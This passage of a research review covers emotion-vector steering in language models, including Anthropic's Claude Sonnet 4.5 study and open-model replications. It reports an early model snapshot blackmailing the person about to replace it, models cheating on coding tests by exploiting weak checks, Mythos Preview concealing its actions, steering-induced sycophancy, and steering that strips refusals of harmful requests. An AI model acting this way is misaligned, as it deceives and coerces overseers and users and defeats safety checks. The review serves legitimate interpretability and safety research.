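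Their method also varies the push along the sentence, but by switching it on and off. It reads how closely the current activations already match the target emotion, and it steers more often when they lag behind. If e is the shortfall at the current token and ē is a running average of recent shortfalls, the probability of steering that token is:

p = p₀ + 1.0 × e + 0.2 × ē, kept between 0 and 1

With a base rate p₀ of 0.10 (an invented figure), a shortfall of 0.30 and a running average of 0.22 give a probability of 0.44. A token that already exceeds the target by 0.25 gives a negative number, so the program does not steer it. Steering about half the tokens this way produced 89% to 92% of the emotional shift produced by steering all of them, and it degraded the output much less. On general instructions with fear as the target, the perplexity of Gemma 2 2B was 23.0 unsteered, 25.4 with half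 the tokens steered and 48.6 with all of them steered.

In the published samples, prompting alone "fails to achieve a consistent shift". When prompted to continue "Nothing but net. He got a" sadly, the model wrote about a boy with a perfect score on a maths test and proud parents. When prompted for fear, it answered "Let's be friends!!" with "I'm scared!", which is on target but very short.

Several things separate this result from the others:

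| Study | Models | Task | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Do LLMs "Feel"?* | Assistants | Reply to an event in two sentences | GPT-4o-mini, yes or no |
| Xu and colleagues | Assistants | Answer a question | GPT-4.1-mini, three scores |
| Eshraghi and colleagues | Base models | Continue half a neutral text | Emotion classifier |

The type of model is probably the most important factor. A base model has had no training as an assistant, so it treats an instruction as more text to continue. The last two studies both used Llama 3.1 8B. In the assistant version, an instruction beat every vector on broad sentiment requests, while in the base version steering did better. The studies also used different tasks and judges, so this comparison is only suggestive. Running both versions on the same half-texts would show whether the type of model explains the difference.

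The scoring may also have favoured steering. Eshraghi and colleagues built their vectors from GoEmotions texts to which the classifier gave a probability above 0.9 for the emotion, then scored the output with the same classifier. They did also use it to choose the prompt wording, and they conclude from this that a method that beats their prompts beats prompt engineering in general. That goes too far for base models, which continue text and so might respond better to a few sad sentences than to a request. The researchers limit their other conclusions to base models and leave assistants to future work.

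### When more strength gives less emotion

Unlike the prompts in these tests, every steering vector needs a strength, and the results depend heavily on which one is chosen. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours at strengths from 1 to 20. The requested trait peaked at a low to moderate strength and then faded, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. Readers of the German study's texts also saw joy peak and then decline. Past the peak, the text is probably too incoherent to express anything.

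A developer can't easily predict the peak. Across 50 behaviours, Bas and Novak found effectively no correlation (−0.045) between how much the positive and negative examples differed and how well steering worked. More examples did help. With the "vegan" persona, vectors built from more data could be used at higher strengths before the text broke down.

GPT-4.1 scored how strongly each trait came through, from 0 to 100. The category averages for steering and for prompting the same Llama model were:

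| Category | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Steering is competitive with prompting on dispositions, such as personality traits, but fails when the model needs particular knowledge or vocabulary. Emotional tone is probably a disposition too, because one personality trait, neuroticism, is a tendency towards anxiety and low mood.

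Steering narrowly won on personality, but its replies were less relevant and coherent than prompted ones. Steered replies averaged 44.0 for relevance and 49.3 for coherence, while prompted replies averaged about 80 and about 88. These averages cover all the trials and may include steering strengths that no developer would choose, so they probably exaggerate the damage. The table compares only trait scores, so it doesn't show the damage.

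### Adding fine-tuning to the comparison

None of these five studies compares prompting, steering and fine-tuning on the same emotion task. In Kim's valence and arousal experiment, training hit the targets more accurately than prompting, but the experiment did not test a steering vector.

The nearest substitute is AxBench, a benchmark of 500 varied concepts for each model, which Heyman and Vandeputte used alongside their personality tests. A model judge scores concept, fluency and relevance, and the combined scale runs from 0 to 2:

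| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Difference vector, one layer | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.714 | – |
| Prompt | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| Trained varying push, all layers | 0.871 | 1.120 |

Fine-tuning performs slightly worse than prompting on the small model, and its LoRA form performs far worse on the larger one. But it had only 72 training examples per concept, while ExTES has 11,177 dialogues. The concepts also came from features inside Gemma, and many have nothing to do with tone. Fine-tuning could well rank higher on emotion, because a warm or consoling manner runs through every reply, and training on thousands of conversations instils that kind of broad habit.

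## Changing emotion representations in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The comparisons of prompting, steering and fine-tuning mostly measured the emotion in a model's text. Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic also studied behavior. They extracted emotion vectors from Claude Sonnet 4.5, then raised or lowered some of them while the model chose between tasks, answered users and worked under pressure. This changed the model's choices, sometimes without visibly changing its tone.

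### From 205,200 stories to 171 vectors

Claude wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics for each of 171 emotion words. In each story, a character feels the emotion. The researchers read ten stories for each of 30 emotions to check that the emotion came through. They then ran the stories through the model and averaged the activations from the 50th token onwards, because the emotion may not be apparent before that.

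If m(e) is the average for emotion e over all its stories, the vector takes two more steps:

u(e) = m(e) − the average of m over all 171 emotions

v(e) = u(e) − Σ (u(e) · p_k) p_k

The first step removes what all the emotional stories have in common, much as Konen and colleagues did with Reddit comments. The second removes the directions p_k along which activations vary most in emotionally neutral conversations, taking enough directions to account for half of the variation. If u(e) is (0.4, 0.9) and the neutral conversations vary only in the first number, v(e) is (0, 0.9). EmoVec also deletes directions, but it takes them from emotional answers, so it is much more likely to delete emotion too. The uncleaned vectors gave noisier readings but the same general findings.

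### How the vectors respond to context

Vectors for similar emotions point in similar directions. When the researchers sorted the vectors into ten clusters, joy was grouped with excitement, sadness with grief, and anger with hostility. The main axis of variation runs from fear and panic to joy and optimism and accounts for 26% of the variance. The second axis accounts for 15% and separates serene states from angry or playful ones. The correlations between these axes and human ratings of valence and arousal were calculated from the 45 emotion words that also appear in the human study.

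The vectors respond to the meaning of a message as well as its wording. In one test, a user reported feeling great after taking the painkiller Tylenol and asked for help getting more. The "terrified" reading in the later layers was higher when the dose was 8,000 mg than when it was 1,000 mg, although the user sounded equally cheerful. In another test, a user said their marriage had been either "really good" or "really hard" lately, then described an anniversary party in identical words. In the late layers, the readings still differed during the description, and just before the reply the "happy" reading was much higher in the good version.

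Much of a reply's tone appears to be in place before its first word. Readings of the emotion representations just before the reply predicted its emotion better (r = 0.87) than readings at the end of the user's message (r = 0.59). The "loving" reading rose just before the reply in all eight test conversations, including one where the user called the previous answer useless.

While Claude writes a story, the emotion readings in its activations follow the character's emotions, and they may return to the assistant's at the end. Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting emotional state in the activations, though the model can use attention to retrieve emotion readings from earlier tokens. The emotion vectors come from pretraining, and later training changes how strongly they activate. Sofroniew and colleagues also found that later training of Sonnet 4.5 increased activation of the "broody", "gloomy"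 and "reflective" vectors and decreased that of "enthusiastic" and "exasperated". This fits the view that assistant training makes default replies calmer.

### What the researchers claim about feeling

Sofroniew and colleagues say that Claude has "functional emotions", meaning that internal representations of emotion concepts produce patterns of expression and behaviour modelled on people under the influence of an emotion. They state that this doesn't imply any subjective experience and that the mechanisms may differ greatly from those in a brain.

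The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) argue in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* that even the word "functional" goes too far. In their view, an emotion must interpret a situation flexibly and reorganise attention, decision speed and motivation in response. They accept that Claude partly meets the first condition. On the second, they find only that it has learned to represent emotional concepts, which influence its output as any other feature of the context would. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) similarly treats the evidence as evidence of emotion concepts, not of complete artificial emotions.

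Goldenberg and Gross make a sound distinction between a concept of fear and a state of fear, but their claim that nothing in the model narrows its attention is less convincing. A transformer computes its attention weights from its activations, so adding a vector at a middle layer can change what the later layers attend to. Researchers could measure whether the "afraid" vector narrows attention as fear does in people.

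### Preferences and flattery

To test whether the vectors affect choices, the researchers had Claude choose between 64 activities, presented in 4,032 pairs, and converted its choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, formatting data into tables 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. Activities that produced a higher "blissful" reading tended to score higher (r = 0.71), and those with a higher "hostile" reading tended to score lower (r = −0.74).

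The researchers then added an emotion vector while the model read the descriptions of half the activities. The "blissful" vector raised those activities' Elo scores by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had won half its comparisons with a rival would win about 77% of them with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile". Across 35 vectors, the size of the shift closely followed each vector's original correlation (r = 0.85).

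Steering Claude toward "happy", "loving" or "calm" also led it to agree with inaccurate statements, according to neuroscientist Nicole Rust's essay in The Transmitter, *What can AI teach us about ‘emotions’?* Lowering the positive vectors reduced sycophancy but made the replies harsher. Pulipaka and colleagues found a similar trade-off with prompts, and Ibrahim and colleagues found that warmth and agreement rose together after fine-tuning. Since all three methods linked a warmer tone to more agreement, the effect is unlikely to be specific to steering.

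### Misconduct under pressure

Two of Anthropic's standard evaluations put the model under pressure. In the first, it plays an office assistant that is about to be replaced and has the means to blackmail the person responsible. An early, unreleased snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail in 22% of trials, though the released model rarely does. Goldenberg and Gross report that the rate rose to 72% when the researchers steered the model towards "desperate" and away from "calm", and fell to 0% when they steered it in the opposite direction. Sofroniew and colleagues describe the effect of each vector separately, reporting that "desperate" raised the rate and "calm" lowered it.

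Other emotions had less orderly effects. Moderate steering towards anger raised the rate, but under strong steering the model stopped acting strategically and threw away its leverage. Steering away from "nervous" also raised the rate, so reducing an unpleasant emotion doesn't reliably make a model behave better.

In the second evaluation, the model gets programming tasks that it can't complete honestly but can pass by exploiting a weakness in the tests. The "desperate" reading rose after each failed attempt, peaked when the model considered cheating and fell once the cheat passed the tests. Steering towards "desperate" made cheating more common, and steering towards "calm" made it less common.

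### Composed text, changed conduct

Lowering "calm" increased cheating about as much as raising "desperate" did, but the text was quite different. With "calm" lowered, the model wrote outbursts in capital letters and openly wondered whether it was supposed to cheat. With "desperate" raised, its reasoning was sometimes methodical, with no sign of emotion.

The difference may arise because the vector does more than make matching words more likely, such as "urgent" and "bankrupt" for "desperate". The later layers also use the altered activations to predict what happens next in the text, including what a person in that state would do. The source stories presumably contain both the words and the actions of desperate characters.

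Suppose, with invented figures, that steering triples the odds of anything associated with desperation. In a page of methodical reasoning about code, the probability of an outburst would rise from 0.0001 to 0.0003, so one would still almost never appear. The probability of taking a dishonest shortcut would rise from 0.30 to 0.56. Steering too weak to change the wording could therefore change a decision that was already close. The Anthropic researchers didn't test this explanation.

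Reading a steered model's output for tone therefore won't show a developer whether only the tone has changed. An emotion classifier, like most human readers, would probably have rated the composed cheating as neutral. The developer also has to test whether the steered model still corrects false claims and admits failure. Steering toward "calm", which seems an obvious choice for a customer service bot, reduced misconduct in both evaluations but also made Claude more sycophantic.

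Sofroniew and colleagues warn that training a model not to express emotion may leave the representations in place and teach it to mask them. They suggest monitoring the activity of representations such as "desperate" while the model is in use, to detect problems earlier than would be possible from the text alone.

### Emotions or situations

*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) offers another interpretation of the same results. The model may represent situations, such as having few options left or being watched, and the emotion vectors may capture the part of these situations that people usually describe in emotional terms. Steering towards "calm" might then change the tone of the text while the model still behaves like someone with no options left.

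The best evidence for this comes from a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. In one set of tests, pleasant emotion vectors increased its destructive actions and unpleasant ones reduced them, the opposite of what the results for "desperate" would suggest. Vectors for paranoia and for perfectionism, a personality trait, both reduced destructive actions. Peiris infers that both put the model into a careful, risk-aware context.

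Peiris also argues that if desperation drove the cheating, stronger desperation should look desperate. This argument is weaker, because people can act on desperation while sounding composed. But Peiris proposes a good test, which is to check the emotion readings from episodes where Mythos Preview concealed its actions. Anthropic had examined these episodes with other tools but had not reported emotion readings for them. If the readings stayed flat, monitoring for desperation would miss some of the behaviour that matters most.

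Peiris and Anthropic disagree about what the vectors represent, but on either account they carry more than tone.

### The same geometry in other models

Several teams have looked for the same arrangement in models with public weights. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, had Claude write another 205,200 stories to the original design and ran them through Google's Gemma 2 27B, a base model. For *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, a team at ETH Zurich used two smaller assistants and had each of them write stories, nine per emotion, so that each model could read both sets. These are the correlations between the two main axes and human ratings:

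| Model | Who wrote the stories | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 2 27B, base | Claude | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Gemma | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Apertus | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Apertus-8B | Gemma | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Apertus-8B | Apertus | 0.72 | 0.17 |

The first two rows come from a layer about two thirds of the way through the model, while the others use the best layer for each case, which slightly favors the small models. The Zurich team also used a different set of human ratings.

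Valence appears in every model, but the results for arousal depend heavily on the method. Hollowell's figure of 0.67 for arousal is as high as Claude's, but it held only in the later layers and with all 171 emotions. With random sets of 27 emotions, the median fell to 0.43, so Hollowell doesn't count arousal as replicated.

The small models also differ in where valence appears. In Apertus-8B, the correlation stays near zero for the first half of its 32 layers and passes 0.60 at layer 21. In Gemma-4-E4B, it peaks at layer 13 or 16 of 42, depending on the stories, and then drops, falling close to zero by layer 18 with the Apertus stories. The overall arrangement of Gemma's vectors barely changes over those layers, so they probably still encode valence, but no longer along the main axis. The valence direction also changes from layer to layer in both models, so a vector from one layer may not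 work at another.

Hollowell found that valence already correlated at 0.48, and arousal at 0.18, in Gemma's token embeddings, the lists of numbers the model starts from before any layer processes the text. Part of this geometry therefore reflects how people use words, as Sofroniew and colleagues expected. Finding it in another model is weak evidence of whether steering would change that model's behavior, and neither replication tested steering.

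### Refusals and the first word of a reply

In *Valence–Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, researchers at the Shanghai AI Lab and two American universities tested how steering affects the behavior of Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen3 models. They made emotion vectors from comments in the GoEmotions dataset and combined them into one direction for valence and one for arousal. They then steered along each direction while the models answered harmful requests and harmless ones that sound suspicious.

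Arousal had the clearer effect. Under the strongest steering toward lower arousal, Llama's refusals of harmless requests rose from 8% to 86% on one test set and from 20% to 86% on another. Under the strongest steering toward higher arousal, its refusals of harmful requests fell from 87% to 5%. Steering along random directions changed the rates by at most two or three percentage points.

The researchers trace this to the words that open a refusal. "I can't" appeared in 77.1% of Llama's refusals and in none of its compliant replies. In the model's final word scores, refusing words such as "can't" lie towards the unpleasant end of the valence scale, while compliant words such as "Here" lie towards the pleasant end. Neurons that promote compliant words also line up better with high arousal. Steering therefore changes which kind of word is likely to come first, and the rest of the reply follows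 from it. On harmful requests, the two measures moved together:

| Push along arousal | Probability that the first token is a refusing one | Replies that refuse |
|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | 96.8% | 93.5% |
| −0.10 | 92.5% | 90.0% |
| None | 89.6% | 86.5% |
| +0.10 | 86.0% | 82.5% |
| +0.30 | 65.4% | 59.5% |

The researchers also tried to show that these words cause the refusals by freezing the scores of 21 refusing and compliant tokens at their unsteered values. Without steering, this should change nothing, because the model would have computed those values anyway, but refusals fell from 86.5% to 26.0%. The description probably leaves out part of the procedure, so the result is hard to interpret.

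The word-based explanation also accounts for only part of refusal. Another direction, which earlier researchers derived from refusals themselves, is nearly perpendicular to the valence and arousal directions. Steering along it at a strength of 0.30 cut refusals of harmful requests to 2.0%, while steering along the arousal direction left them at about 59%.

The same link may explain why upset users get more refusals. When the researchers put each of 15 negative emotional phrases before requests, every phrase moved Llama's activations towards low valence and low arousal, and the phrase that moved them most raised refusals by 30 points. *EmoRSS* (2026) also found that emotional wording made models refuse harmless requests more often. Subtracting the shift caused by the wording at a single position in the text reduced these extra refusals more than steering directly towards compliance did.

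### Conflicting results on agreement

The Llama experiment measured sycophancy with survey questions that test whether a model's answers follow the user's views. On political questions, the sycophancy rate was 78% without steering, 61% with arousal lowered and 84% with arousal raised. Steering valence in either direction reduced the rate, to 47% toward unpleasant and 68% toward pleasant.

This partly contradicts the results from Claude, where "happy" and "calm" both increased sycophancy. Calm is a low-arousal state and happiness a pleasant one, so both should have reduced sycophancy if the Llama results carried over to Claude. The models and the tests were different, and repeating a user's political opinion isn't the same as endorsing a factual mistake. A developer can't assume that a vector that makes one model more agreeable will do the same in another.

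Steering can also affect opinions that have nothing to do with the user. *Auditing Emotion-Vector-Steered Political Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* reports that steering Mistral-7B with pleasant and unpleasant emotions moved its policy answers in opposite political directions. The paper also tested a vector for moral reasoning, which contrasted following rules with weighing consequences. That vector changed Mistral's answers to moral dilemmas but not its political ones, so the political shift is not just an effect of steering in general, though the evidence comes from one small model.

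### Small models, generated stories and strong pushes

The only large commercial models in these studies are Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview. Outsiders can't repeat the experiments on them because Anthropic doesn't release their weights. The models outsiders can steer are much smaller and may behave differently.

A second weakness is that Claude wrote the stories used to define its own emotions, so a habit such as making desperate characters break rules would become part of the "desperate" vector. Hollowell's replication had another developer's model read Claude's stories. This avoids deriving a model's vectors from its own writing, but the vectors still depend on Claude's idea of each emotion. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) also found that the extraction method, its settings and even the numerical precision of the calculation each change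 the vectors, so a single correlation between two studies is unreliable evidence of whether they agree.

The third concern is the strength of the steering. In the preference experiment, the steering vector was half as long as the model's typical activations, ten times the length of the largest one used in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* The model only had to pick A or B, so a breakdown would not have shown up as garbled text, although the researchers separately checked how steering affected its understanding of the options.

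Llama's largest changes in refusal came at a steering strength of 0.45, but the researchers report that fewer than 2% of replies were abnormal only up to 0.20. Above that, some of the drop in refusals may be due to replies that no longer made sense. Refusals of harmful requests also rose to 94% under moderate steering towards unpleasantness, then fell to 30% under the strongest, which the researchers attribute to a side effect on arousal. Steering did little damage at low strengths. Llama's score on mathematics problems stayed within one point up to 0.10, and its score for following instructions stayed within two points up to 0.20.

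*Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) found that steering made some small models produce coherent text with a new emotion, while others repeated themselves or produced nonsense. The outcome depended more on a model's architecture than on its size, so a steering strength that is safe for one model may not be safe for another.
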